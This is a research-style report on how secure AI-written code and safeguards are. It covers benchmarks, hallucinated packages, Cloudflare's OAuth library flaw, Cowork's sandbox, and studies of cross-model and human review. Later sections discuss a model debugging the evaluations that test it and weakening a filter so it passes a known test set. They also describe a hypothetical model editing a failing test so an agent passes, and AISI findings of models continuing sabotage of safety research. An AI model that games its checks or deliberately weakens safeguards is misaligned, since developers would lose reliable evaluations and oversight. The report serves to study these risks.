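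Haynes gives an example from a compiler, which translates code into a form a computer can run. The secure version copies a list's contents before it records the list's new length. Reversing those steps creates a serious flaw, yet every functional test in the project still passes. Haynes argues that tests describe what code should do and are poor at covering what an attacker should be unable to do.

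### Do different models leave the same flaws?

Haynes notes that almost the same share of working code from Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra was secure, although the models come from different companies. Haynes suggests that the cause lies more in the problem than in either model. But two models could each leave 57% of their working solutions insecure and still fail on quite different tasks.

Compagna's results for the 13 earlier pairs are more informative because they show how many tasks the pairs solved between them. At least one pair produced a secure solution for 59 of the 179 tasks, and none did for the other 120. If the pairs had succeeded independently at their individual rates, about 52 tasks would have had no secure solution. For 103 of the 120, at least one pair wrote working code, but none of that code was secure.

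Compagna concludes, more hopefully, that the 22 tasks that exactly one pair solved securely suggest different agents have distinct strengths in security. But with success rates this low, many tasks would have only one successful pair by luck. If the pairs' successes were independent, there would have been about 68 such tasks, three times the actual number.

The overlap doesn't show that the models share a particular blind spot, because the 13 pairs used only nine different models, some tasks are harder than others, and a few of the remaining tests may still be too strict. But for most of the tasks, the problem wasn't that the models couldn't write the feature, and Fable 5.1 alone later solved 67 tasks securely, more than Compagna had counted for all 13 pairs together.

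Models sometimes differ. Zhao and colleagues examined access-control flaws, which include missing permission checks, and measured what share of working solutions were secure. In developer tools, the share was a third for Claude Sonnet 4 and zero for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In AI applications, it was zero for Claude and half for Gemini. These figures come from small groups of tasks, but they suggest that developers can't rely on one model for permission checks in every kind of software.

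### Larger and newer models

Veracode reports that model size made almost no difference in its tests. Small, medium and large models all averaged between 51% and 53%, and models specialized for coding did no better than general ones. The overall average of 56% is higher than all three size averages, so it must cover a different selection of models. It has risen only slightly, from 55%.

The SusVibes scores have risen much more. Of the working code that Opus 4.6 wrote in Cursor, 13% was secure, compared with 43% for Fable 5.1, released less than a year later. Veracode's average includes weak models as well as strong ones, so it can stay flat while the best models improve.

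More capable models don't always write safer code. Zhao and colleagues compared four models on tasks that all of them could do, so that producing more working code wouldn't raise a model's security score. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest functional score in every harness but the highest share of secure solutions, at 30.4%, compared with 21.4% for its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

Similarly, Fable 5.1 beat Opus 5 because it produced more working code, though a slightly smaller share of that code was secure. These results exclude solutions that Endor Labs judged the models to have memorized from their training data. With those included, Opus 5 would have been ahead, solving 46.4% of tasks securely against 41.3% for Fable 5.1. Memorizing a published fix would be little help with a new safeguard, so the figures that exclude memorized solutions are more relevant here.

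### Security reminders and second passes

In the main SusVibes experiments, agents scored low despite a general reminder to write secure code. Zhao and colleagues then tried two stronger instructions with Claude Sonnet 4 in SWE-Agent. In one, the agent first chose the likely weaknesses from a list and then wrote the code with them in mind. In the other, the researchers told the agent exactly which kind of weakness to avoid.

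| Instruction | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 57.0% | 11.8% | 21% |
| Agent identifies likely weaknesses first | 50.0% | 14.5% | 29% |
| Researchers name the weakness | 55.4% | 15.1% | 27% |

The stronger instructions made working code more likely to be secure but also caused the agent to break some features it had previously written correctly. The net gain was five or six tasks out of 186. Compagna puts the uncertainty of a single run on this benchmark at two to three percentage points, so much of that gain could be luck.

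When the agent had to identify the weaknesses itself, it chose about seven per task, although most tasks had only one. Its choices included only 56% of the relevant weaknesses when its code worked but was insecure, and 67% when the code was secure. Identifying the risk therefore seems to help, but even when the researchers named the weakness, nearly three-quarters of the working solutions contained a flaw.

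An instruction to "avoid access-control flaws" doesn't specify who may read the error log. Tenzai tried a more specific approach, in which an agent analysed each prompt and added security requirements before coding began. Tenzai also tried giving general security instructions and having the coding agent review its own work. It says these techniques solved many of the problems but not all. This result is more encouraging than the SusVibes result, perhaps because Tenzai's applications lacked standard protections that an agent can add when asked.

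### What the comparison with people can show

Neither experiment shows whether people would have done better. Tenzai compared agents only with each other, and every SusVibes task is one a programmer got wrong the first time. The original human versions would all score zero on security, but only because Zhao and colleagues selected them for their flaws. A benchmark built from a particular model's mistakes would make people look good for the same reason.

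The tasks show that models often repeat human oversights. Of the 156 working solutions by Fable 5.1, 89 failed security tests for a flaw that the original programmer had also left in. But to find out whether people and models overlook the same things more often than by chance, researchers would also need comparable features that people had written securely. Almeida and colleagues had both flawed and sound human code, but only for contest problems that didn't involve security.

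Many of the flaws in SusVibes had already got past the people who maintained the software, which gives developers reason to be cautious about relying on a human reviewer to catch flaws in an AI-written safeguard.

### Packages that do not exist

Models also don't check whether the software they refer to exists. Programs commonly rely on packages, which are ready-made pieces of code that developers download from a public registry. Models sometimes recommend a package that has a plausible name but was never published. *PackMonitor* (2026) warns that attackers can collect the names that models invent most often and publish malicious packages under them.

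*When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) credits Spracklen and colleagues, and Krishna and colleagues, with the foundational studies of invented package names. Both found that the rate depends on the model, its size and the programming language. *PackMonitor* describes an evaluation, apparently the one by Spracklen and colleagues, that collected over a million recommendations from 16 models in response to about 40,000 programming questions. Forrester's *Secure Vibe Coding* cites rates of over 20% for open models and 5% for commercial ones.

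*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that 24.7% of the Python packages recommended by eight models did not exist. The rate varied widely, reaching 48% for one small Qwen model. A count can overstate the problem if it treats modules from Python's standard library as invented because they don't appear in the package registry. Here, that mistake would have raised the average to 32.3%.

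Letting the models retrieve reference material before answering reduced the rate to 11.5%. Three of the other six methods the researchers tried raised it. Those three changed how a model chooses its next word without giving it new information about which packages exist.

These rates don't show how often two models invent the same package name. If the names differ, a reviewing model from another company might flag the package as unfamiliar. Names that recur are more dangerous because an attacker who registers one can reach many users, and a second model may treat the package as genuine.

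An ordinary program can look up each package name in the registry without relying on any model's memory. This catches nonexistent packages only until an attacker registers their names, after which the lookup succeeds. OWASP therefore recommends automatically blocking packages below a minimum age, treating packages as suspicious if they have few downloads or their publisher has no others, and keeping a list of approved packages.

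## What is known about AI-written safeguards already in use?

Benchmarks of generated code leave out much of the correction and review that engineers do before a company releases software. Few companies have published enough to show how engineers do this for a safeguard. Cloudflare, which runs a large network for hosting and protecting websites, is an exception. In 2025 it released an authorization library written largely with Claude, and the code's public change history includes the prompts.

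### What the Cloudflare library decides

The library implements OAuth, a standard that lets a program use part of someone's account without learning the password. OAuth matters for AI agents because many of them reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which uses OAuth to establish who is connecting, as Cloudflare's *Securing MCP servers* explains.

Suppose Ana wants an AI agent to read her calendar, and the calendar service uses Cloudflare's library. The process has five steps:

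1. The agent's app registers with the calendar service and lists its return addresses, the web addresses to which the service may send Ana back.
2. The app sends Ana to the service with a request that names the app and one return address.
3. Ana logs in and agrees. The service sends her browser to the return address with a temporary code.
4. The app exchanges the code for an access token, a secret string that it attaches to every later request.
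5. The service answers a request for calendar data only if the token is valid.

The service has to identify Ana, show her the request and decide which permissions to grant. The library keeps the register of apps, issues the codes and tokens, and checks the token each time. Cloudflare tells developers that the code behind the library needs no checks of its own. A developer who follows this advice has no second check if the library gives a token to the wrong person.

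The same fault would also affect every service that uses the library. Version 0.0.5 had about 59,000 downloads a week in the summer of 2025. Many of those were probably automated, so the number of services was much smaller.

### How people checked Claude's code

Kenton Varda, the engineer who led the project, expected Claude to produce terrible code he could laugh at, but the first results changed his mind. According to Cloudflare, security experts then reviewed every line and compared it with the published OAuth standards. They made many improvements, mostly by prompting Claude again and reviewing its output.

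In a comment reproduced by Willison (2025), Varda said the library took a few days to write with AI and would have taken weeks or perhaps months by hand. He called the project "a pretty ideal use case" because it implemented a well-known standard on a well-known platform. A company that writes its own rules for what an agent may delete has no such standard, so its reviewers have less to check the code against.

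The review caught at least one serious mistake. The library encrypts some of the data attached to each approval so that only someone with a valid token can read it. An early version by Claude stored a backup copy of the encryption key alongside the data, which would have made the encryption pointless. Varda noticed this and told Claude to remove the copy.

Prompting didn't always work. A pseudonymous commenter, infinitebattery, quotes a note from the project's history about a bug that a person corrected by hand after Claude had failed several times to fix it.

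Varda also had the model write tests, which he thought were fairly thorough. So one model wrote most of the code and at least some of the tests, and people with relevant expertise reviewed the result.

### The check that was missing

At the end of April 2025, about two months after work on the library began, Cloudflare disclosed that the library lacked a basic check. An OAuth server must confirm that the return address in a request is one the app has registered, both when the request arrives (step 2 of the example) and when the app exchanges its code (step 4). The library checked the address only in step 4.

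OSV's *@cloudflare/workers-oauth-provider missing validation of redirect_uri on authorize endpoint* (2025), which reproduces Cloudflare's advisory, describes the earlier check as much more important than the later one. Without it, an attacker could have obtained a user's credentials and impersonated that user, but only if the service automatically approved apps that the user had approved before. The library left that choice to each service, and many services do approve such apps automatically.

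Ordinary use would not have exposed the omission, because a legitimate app sends an address it has registered, and the library handled such requests correctly. The missing ownership check on the reading lists was invisible in ordinary use for the same reason.

Cloudflare disclosed a second flaw at the same time, this one involving PKCE, a further OAuth protection that lets a server confirm that the app exchanging a code is the one that began the request. An attacker could cause the library to skip this check, according to OSV's *@cloudflare/workers-oauth-provider PKCE bypass via downgrade attack* (2025). In both cases the library contained code for the right kind of check but did not always apply it.

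The advisories rate the flaws 6.0 and 5.3 out of 10, which is medium severity. *Workers Oauth Provider CloudFlare Workers Oauth Provider*, from stack.watch, gives the library's two 2025 vulnerabilities an average score of 7.95, presumably because it uses a different scoring method.

It is not publicly known who found the missing address check. MITRE's *CVE-2025-4143* (2025), the official record of the flaw, credits no finder and lists the means of discovery as unknown. It would be useful to know, because the author, the tests and the reviewers all missed the flaw. If a scanner or another model found it, that would be some evidence that such a tool can detect what Claude and its reviewers overlooked. The record also includes an assessment from 1 May 2025 that lists no exploitation.

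Version 0.0.5 of the library fixed both flaws. According to the vulnerability database of Miggo, a security company, the developers added the missing check on the return address and a test that sends an unregistered address and expects a refusal. Cloudflare offered no other fix, so each service then had to install the new version.

### Who forgot the check?

According to the advisory, the library's author knew about the requirement and thought about it a lot while designing the library, but then forgot to make sure the check was in the code. This explanation doesn't mention Claude.

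Forgetting explains why Varda didn't ask for the check, or didn't notice that it was missing, but not why the other safeguards on the process also failed. Claude had written most of the library and probably left out the check, although the requirement is prominent in the OAuth standards. The tests didn't cover it. Reviewers who compared the code with those standards also missed the omission, perhaps because every line that was there could be correct.

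This looks much like the invented filter that stopped only deletions, but that filter's author had misread the specification. Here, the later check shows that the requirement was known. In that respect, the omission is closer to the incomplete straight-line check in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

The case shows that a model, its tests and expert reviewers can all miss the same omission, but not how often they do. Measuring that would require a count of all the checks Claude left out, including those somebody noticed in time. The public history contains some of these, such as the backup key, but it won't contain mistakes that Varda corrected before he saved a change.

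The case also doesn't show that people would have done better on their own. Before language models, ForgeRock's OAuth software had hundreds of security bugs, according to one of its developers, despite expert review and hundreds of thousands of automated tests on every change. That product did much more than Cloudflare's library, so their bug totals aren't comparable. Varda has said that most of the bugs he saw Claude produce were ones he would expect from an average human engineer.

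As of June 2026, stack.watch listed no new vulnerabilities in the library for that year. The developers were still updating it in March 2026. Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source projects, lists a file of the kind used to instruct coding agents, so AI probably still writes some of the code.

A year without new reports is mildly reassuring, more so than for most software, because the library attracted a lot of attention for having been written by an AI system. Varda guessed that it had received a hundred times more review than anything else he had written. An AI-written permission check inside a company's private software would not get that attention, so its flaws could go unreported for much longer.

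### Claude Cowork

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's desktop agent for everyday office tasks, such as sorting files or preparing documents. Its developers said in January 2026 that Claude Code had written essentially all of it. Anthropic hasn't published Cowork's code or its history, so outsiders can't see who wrote a particular check or how anyone reviewed it. However, there is public information about how Cowork limits the agent.

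Those limits depend on what the agent is doing, according to Anthropic.

| Action | Where it happens | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading or changing a file in a folder the user has connected | Directly on the user's computer | Cowork's own permission system |
| Fetching a web page | Directly on the user's computer | Cowork's own permission system, which applies the organization's network settings |
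| Running a command or a program that Claude has written | In a virtual machine that runs Linux | The hypervisor, plus restrictions on network access and on requests to the operating system |

A hypervisor runs virtual machines and keeps them separate from the rest of the computer. Cowork uses Apple's hypervisor on a Mac and Microsoft's on Windows. Willison (2026) lists these among the main components of Anthropic's sandboxes, along with Seatbelt and Bubblewrap for Claude Code and Google's gVisor for the Claude website. All of these components predate coding agents, so "essentially all" of Cowork can't include the hypervisor.

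The security company Pluto Security examined Cowork's virtual machine on a Mac, found few extra restrictions inside, and concluded that nearly all the protection came from that barrier. This is hard to reconcile with the restrictions Anthropic lists in the last row of the table. Pluto and Anthropic may be describing different versions of Cowork, or Anthropic may apply some of the restrictions in places that Pluto didn't count. Pluto did find that gVisor handles the machine's network traffic.

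If the developers' statement is accurate, Claude wrote the other parts, including the permission system and the code that sets up the virtual machine. As in many other products, the agent can change a spreadsheet either directly, with only the permission system restricting it, or by running a program inside the virtual machine.

The second route has a much older and better tested barrier, but the two routes may not be independent. The virtual machine needs access to the spreadsheet, and Cowork presumably uses the same list of connected folders to grant it. If a bug put the wrong folder on that list, the permission system would allow changes there, and even a flawless hypervisor would give the virtual machine access to it.

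Cowork has also come to rely more on its newer code. At first the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026). Anthropic later moved the part that handles the conversation and chooses the next action onto the user's computer. The permission system now controls direct file changes, which the hypervisor used to contain.

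Anthropic has revised its designs after failures. InfoQ mentions failures at trust boundaries, where something passes from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one, and along network routes that the sandbox permitted. A list of permitted addresses can stop an agent from contacting an unknown website, but not from sending a permitted one a file that the user didn't want sent. People make such design mistakes too, so these failures are weak evidence about the quality of AI-written code.

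Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) divides an agent's risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Anthropic says better training and safeguards have steadily made failures less likely, while the possible damage has grown because agents have more access. A year earlier, the company would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but such access is now routine.

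Anthropic relies heavily on fixed limits on what an agent can reach. For example, an agent can't leak a password that never enters its sandbox, even if a user is careless, an attacker interferes or the model finds an unexpected workaround. Such a limit doesn't require any model to recognize a dangerous action, so it avoids one source of shared error. It still depends on the code that keeps the password out, and Claude may have written that code for Cowork.

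Open-source agents are easier to compare widely because anyone can read their safeguards. A June 2026 survey found that 10 of 11 open-source agents shared a weakness in their command filters. Nobody has established whether people or AI wrote those filters, so the result is evidence of shared design habits but not evidence that AI authorship contributed to the weakness.

### A model that debugged its own evaluations

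Developers also use software to test a model before they release it, and the results help them decide which restrictions the agent needs. If the model under test helps to write or repair this software, an error shared by the model and the software can affect that decision.

In February 2026, Anthropic disclosed in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's testing, that its staff had used the model extensively to debug the infrastructure used to evaluate it, analyse results and fix problems. They had done so under time pressure. Anthropic noted the risk that a misaligned model, one with aims its developers didn't intend, could influence the systems that measure its capabilities.

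Anthropic thought the risk was not significant. Its investigations had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent misalignment in the model, and it had also examined the model's ability to hide unwanted behaviour. It said this kind of risk would need attention as models became more capable and did more of the development work.

This reasoning is sensible but partly circular. The investigations that cleared the model were also evaluations, so they are good evidence only if the model hadn't distorted them. Anthropic could avoid this circularity by using tests the model had never touched or results from outsiders.

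The reasoning also leaves out honest mistakes. Suppose an evaluation checks whether an agent destroys files it should leave alone, and it reports a violation when the agent overwrites one with an empty file. A developer asks the same model to find out why the test keeps failing. The model counts only deletion as destruction, so it treats the test as too strict and changes it so that the agent passes. The model has no hidden aims in this example, so a search for misalignment would find nothing, but the evaluation can no longer detect the agent's mistake.

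### Honest error and deliberate weakening

A model could also weaken a safeguard on purpose, and the resulting code might look exactly like an honest mistake. There is no sign that Claude deliberately left the check out of Cloudflare's library, and Varda's account gives an ordinary explanation, but the code alone can't show whether it did. Better evidence would come from the model's reasoning, or from repeated trials that test whether it omits the check more often when it has something to gain.

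A test that would probably catch an honest mistake can miss a deliberate weakness. If an honest mistake makes a filter miss 1% of dangerous cases, a set of 300 randomly chosen dangerous cases has about a 95% chance of including at least one that the filter misses. An author who wanted the filter to fail and knew which cases were in the set could make sure that the filter caught all of them. New random cases would help, but only if the weakness was fairly broad. If it affected one dangerous case in a million, 300 new cases would have about a 0.03% chance of revealing it.

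Deliberate weakening could also make failures more closely correlated than a shared blind spot would. A reviewer with the same blind spot as the author may still happen to catch a flaw the author missed, since even repeated runs of one model differ. If both had the aim of keeping a flaw in place, the reviewer would have a reason to approve it every time. Replacing the reviewer with a different model would then help only if that model didn't share the aim.

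In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, checked whether models would sabotage AI safety research. It gave them the role of coding agents inside an AI company and asked them to help with the research. The institute found no confirmed case in which a model began to sabotage the research on its own initiative. Some models often refused to help, but the person who asked can see a refusal.

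In another test, the institute placed models partway through a task in which earlier steps had already begun to undermine the research. Some models continued the sabotage in a small share of cases. This test is more artificial because the model didn't choose to start the sabotage, but a similar situation could arise with safeguards. A coding agent often takes over work that another agent has started, and if the earlier agent had weakened a permission check, the later one would have to notice and repair it.

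These results make widespread, spontaneous sabotage by the tested models look unlikely. They are weaker evidence against rare sabotage, which a limited number of trials could easily miss, and against sabotage by models that behave well in trials because they recognize a test. The tasks concerned safety research in general, so the results don't directly measure how models behave when writing a sandbox, a filter or a permission check.

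## Does review by another model or by a person catch what the author missed?

Experts read every line of Cloudflare's library and still overlooked a missing check. To judge how much protection a reviewer adds, a developer needs to know how often the reviewer misses this particular author's flaws. A reviewer's published score is usually an average over flaws by many authors, so a reviewer with a good score can still do poorly on one author's flaws.

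Suppose a company tests a reviewing model on 1,000 flawed programs, 100 of which come from the coding agent it uses.

| Who wrote the flawed program | Programs | Flaws caught | Flaws missed | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other authors | 900 | 680 | 220 | 76% |
| The company's coding agent | 100 | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| All | 1,000 | 700 | 300 | 70% |

If the agent leaves a flaw in 5% of the safeguards it writes, 4% would still have one after review, rather than the 1.5% estimated from the average.

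The table doesn't show why the reviewer misses so many of the agent's flaws. The reviewer may share the agent's blind spots, or those flaws may be hard for anyone to find. A second reviewer could help settle this by examining the same 100 programs. If it also caught about 20, the flaws would probably be hard to find, whereas if it caught 70, the first reviewer would have a particular weakness.

### What AI developers report about their own reviewers

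Anthropic reported in June 2026 that an automated Claude review of every proposed change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat website. All of those bugs had reached users despite the checks in place at the time, so catching a third would have been a substantial improvement.

However, Anthropic presents the bugs as mistakes by its engineers. The figure therefore doesn't measure how well Claude reviews code written by Claude, which is now most of the code the company merges. Anthropic also doesn't say how many false alarms the reviewer would have raised.

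OpenAI's *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the code reviewer in Codex, which uses the same underlying model that writes Codex's code, but with a different task. The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that Codex writes entirely by itself. Of those comments, 46% lead to a code change, compared with 53% of its comments on human-written pull requests.

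Trębacz and colleagues take these similar rates as a sign that the reviewer remains about as effective on Codex's code, but the rates measure only how often its comments are useful. A reviewer could make useful comments and still miss most of the flaws. In a separate test, the reviewer found a consistently smaller share of known bugs in Codex-written code than in human-written code. That share also fell faster for Codex's code when the reviewer had less time to think.

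We would expect this if the reviewer shared the author's blind spots, but Codex's remaining bugs may simply be harder to find. OpenAI didn't report how another company's model did on the same bugs. The test could also understate the problem, because it used only bugs that an earlier reviewing model had found and people had confirmed, so it couldn't include any that they all missed.

OpenAI also chose to let the reviewer miss some real bugs in return for fewer false alarms, since developers ignore a tool that wastes their time. The value of a comment, according to Trębacz and colleagues, is

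P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose a review comment has a 20% chance of being right, checking it takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 5. If the possible bug would take 20 minutes to repair later, the expected saving is 4 − 5 − 4 = −5 minutes, so the reviewer should not post the comment. If the possible bug is a hole in a permission check that would take 20 hours to repair, the expected saving is 240 − 5 − 4 = 231 minutes. A threshold for commenting that suits ordinary code therefore suppresses too many comments on safeguards. OpenAI lets developers adjust the threshold through written instructions, including separate ones for part of a codebase.

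AI products often review code they wrote themselves. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) covers 248,641 AI-written pull requests that an AI system also reviewed. In 84% of them, at least one reviewer was the product that had written the code. GitHub's Copilot did almost all the AI reviews of its own code, while other products did nearly all the AI reviews of code written by Claude Code and Cursor. These figures count products, not models, so they don't show how often a model reviewed its own code. They also don't show how many bugs the reviews caught.

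### One model writes, another reviews

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested every pairing of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 as writer and reviewer on 116 programming contest problems. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft but couldn't run code. It had to submit either the unchanged draft or its own correction as the final program.

| Writer | Reviewer | Failing drafts fixed | Working drafts broken | Final pass rate |
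|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | None | – | – | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 84.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | – | – | 91.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 91.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 82.8% |

As a reviewer, Claude fixed 29 of the 43 failing drafts (67%). It fixed 79% of GPT-5.5's drafts but only 3 of its own 10 (30%), much like the reviewer in the invented table. Here, though, GPT-5.5 reviewed the same drafts and also fixed only 3 of Claude's 10. This suggests those problems were hard for both models, although ten drafts are too few to rule out a blind spot specific to Claude.

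The gain for GPT-5.5's drafts may also have little to do with review. Claude solved 91.4% of the problems from scratch, slightly more than when it corrected GPT-5.5's drafts, so it may have solved many of them afresh instead of finding the error in the draft. In at least one case, Claude only removed formatting that had prevented the test program from reading the answer.

When the roles were reversed and GPT-5.5 revised Claude's programs, the results got worse. GPT-5.5 broke 13 working programs, in one case by replacing a sound method with a faulty one. Xiang and colleagues note that their instructions didn't include a separate step for the reviewer to decide whether the draft needed changing. A reviewer that only comments would do less damage, provided someone checks its comments before acting on them.

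Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, measured only detection. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 short pieces (ten Python modules, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts) and then planted five errors in each. Claude, GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models reviewed them in separate sessions.

In the first round, Claude found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common. GPT-5.4 found 43% of all the errors but only 31% of those Claude had missed (29 of 94). Both models missed the same 65 errors, whereas about 54 shared misses would be expected if their misses were independent.

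Adding a second Claude review helped much less than adding a review by a different model. The first Claude review found 56 errors, and the second found only 8 more, or 9% of those the first had missed. One review by each model found 85 errors in total, compared with 64 for two Claude reviews.

That comparison favours a mixed pair, but it doesn't show that the difference between the models helped. GPT-5.4 alone found as many errors as two Claude reviews. On the 29 pieces that allowed a comparison, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. Claude's results also varied widely, from 56 errors in one round to 29 in another.

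As reviewers, GPT-5.4 caught 58% of factual errors but only 21% of missing functions, and Claude caught 48% and 19%. A missing permission check is a missing function, so averages over all errors probably overstate how well these models would review safeguards.

Song matched the reviewers' comments with the planted errors automatically, and nobody checked the accuracy of the matching by hand. A more basic limit is that Claude planted the errors on purpose, so the test covered only errors Claude could think of, not the dangerous flaws in a safeguard, which are the ones that never occurred to its author.

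### When a model reviews its own code

*Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026) tested whether five models could recognize vulnerabilities in 89 programs they had written. Each program had a security flaw that the model had introduced without being asked to and that a mathematical solver had proved real. When asked to review their own programs for vulnerabilities, the models recognized 70 of the 89 as vulnerable (79%). GPT-4o recognized 12 of its 18, and Mistral Large recognized all 17 of its own.

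So a model can often find a flaw that it failed to avoid, perhaps because a request to look for vulnerabilities makes it consider something the original task didn't mention. This supports using models as reviewers, but the result probably overstates their ability. All 89 programs were vulnerable, so a model that called every program vulnerable would have scored 100%. Many of the flaws were also a familiar type, where a program miscalculates how much memory it needs. A reviewer can recognize that from the code alone, without knowing who should have access to what. Blain and Noiseux founded the company that makes the analysis tool, and the models they tested were older.

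How a developer asks for the review can also matter. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had models write patches for real software bugs and rate how likely each patch was to be correct. They compared ratings from a new conversation with ratings from the conversation in which the model had just written the patch.

In a new conversation, the model rated a randomly chosen working patch above a randomly chosen failing one 99% of the time. The figure fell to 92% when the model rated its patch in the next turn of the same conversation, and to 89% when it did so within the same reply. This was mainly because the models rated failing patches too highly. Telling a model that it had written a patch did not by itself cause this, and giving it more time to reason didn't reliably fix it.

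Tests on mathematics and question answering, rather than code, show a much larger effect. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compares how often models correct an error in their own answer with how often they correct the same error when a user presents it. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites that paper's average "blind spot" rate of 64.5% for 14 open models without special training in reasoning. Adding a word such as "However" after the error made the models more likely to correct it, so missing knowledge doesn't fully explain their failures.

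Reviewing in a new conversation is an easy precaution, but its benefit is uncertain. In Song's experiment, Claude found 28% of the planted errors when reviewing in the original conversation and 27% in a new one, though it raised fewer false alarms in the new one. Claude had planted those errors in separate sessions, so the original conversation may have contained no earlier reasoning to bias its review. A second review in the same conversation found fewer errors and raised more false alarms than a single review in a new one.

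### Tests written by the code's author

A model that writes tests after writing the code can repeat its mistake in the tests' expected results. In the library reading-list example, a test might have Ben request Ana's list and check that it appears. This test exercises the flaw but passes because its expected result is wrong.

*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured how often this kind of dependence hides a fault. Five models wrote programs for tasks from three standard collections. The researchers kept programs that gave wrong answers but passed at least half of the reference tests. Each model then wrote tests, and a fault counted as detected if a test failed on the faulty program but passed on a correct one.

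Tests detected about 14% of the faults when a model wrote them in the conversation that contained the faulty code, and 25% when it wrote them in a new conversation from the task description alone. All five models did better without the code. Giving them both the description and the code was hardly better than giving them the code alone, which suggests that they mostly based their tests on what the program did instead of what it was supposed to do.

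A developer might not notice the difference, because both sets of tests ran more than 95% of the programs' lines on average. Instructions to reason step by step didn't remove the disadvantage. Konstantinou and colleagues suspect that the quality of the expected results explains the gap. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) gives some support for this. In that study, the models' tests detected at most about 30% of faults, even when the models had inputs that triggered the faults and a description of the intended behaviour.

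Hiding the code therefore helps, but the tests still missed three-quarters of the faults. They would have caught a larger share if the researchers had not excluded the easiest faults. The remaining misses may occur because the model misreads the task the same way twice, which a new conversation cannot prevent.

*Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) reports a result that seems to point the other way. Tests written by models miss far more bugs in human-written programs than in model-written ones, which the paper attributes to the tests concentrating on the kinds of mistakes that models make. If so, a model's tests might work fairly well on another model's code. But the human bugs may also have been harder to expose, and a test that catches typical model mistakes can still miss the one that the model writing the test has just made in its own code.

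Tests written by people have an advantage when nobody yet knows what is wrong. *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026) compared tests written by models and by people on real bugs in Python projects. Both sets of tests ran almost the same share of the code. The models' tests were three times as long, but models without information about the bug were unlikely to write tests that targeted the faulty part.

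### How much AI-written code do people still read?

A person may have different blind spots from a model, but that helps only if the person reads the code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had ordered a doubling of output with AI. Pull requests per developer rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. The company's total roughly tripled, while the number of people reviewing pull requests grew by only 50%.

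| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

About half of all pull requests got a human approval without any comment, both before and after the change. For every 100 pull requests before the change, there were about 310 after it. The number with a written human comment rose from about 39 to 65, so people hadn't simply stopped reviewing, but the number without one rose from about 61 to 245.

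The share of pull requests that reverted (undid) an earlier change did not rise. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which is reasonable, because many visibly broken features would have led to more reverts. But the number of reverts per developer rose by a factor of about 1.4. The share stayed low because the total number of pull requests grew faster than the number of reverts.

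A steady revert rate is even less informative about safeguards, because developers revert a change when they notice something has gone wrong. Users complain within hours if a permission check blocks legitimate work, but ordinary users have no reason to report a check that allows too much. He et al. also warn that their measures miss many defects and incidents.

At the company, pull requests labelled as AI-authored were about as likely to get a human review as other pull requests of similar size by the same developer in the same month, and they received slightly more human comments. The larger problem was that reviewers came to pay less attention to all code, whether or not AI wrote it.

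*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar pattern in more than 2,000 code repositories from 224 organizations, most of them AI developers. About 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use received a formal review by someone other than the author, and this rate hardly changed from early 2024 to June 2026. The rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with AI use. Human reviewers' comments, relative to the amount of code, fell to 36% of their early 2024 level for AI-assisted pull requests and 46% for the rest.

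Fewer comments don't necessarily mean more missed flaws. Cleaner code needs fewer comments, and an AI reviewer may already have mentioned the obvious problems. None of these figures measures how often a human reviewer misses a flaw.

### What people find when they look

Direct observations of people checking AI-written code for security are rarer and not encouraging. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes 14 observed sessions in which developers coded with an AI assistant. Only two participants caught security problems that weren't mentioned in the task. The others either didn't review the code for security or were satisfied with code that still had vulnerabilities.

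One of the two participants noticed a flaw much like the one in the reading lists. The assistant had written a function for updating a user's profile that took the user's identity from the request instead of the login session, so anyone could have changed another person's profile. The other participant asked the assistant whether there were further security concerns, and it raised one that the participant hadn't considered. That fits Blain and Noiseux's finding that models often recognize a flaw once asked about security.

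Fourteen sessions are too few to estimate a detection rate, and nobody in these programming sessions had the separate job of reviewer. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) summarizes an earlier experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, but were more likely to believe that their code was secure. If the same overconfidence affects people who approve AI-written safeguards, they may stop looking for flaws too early.

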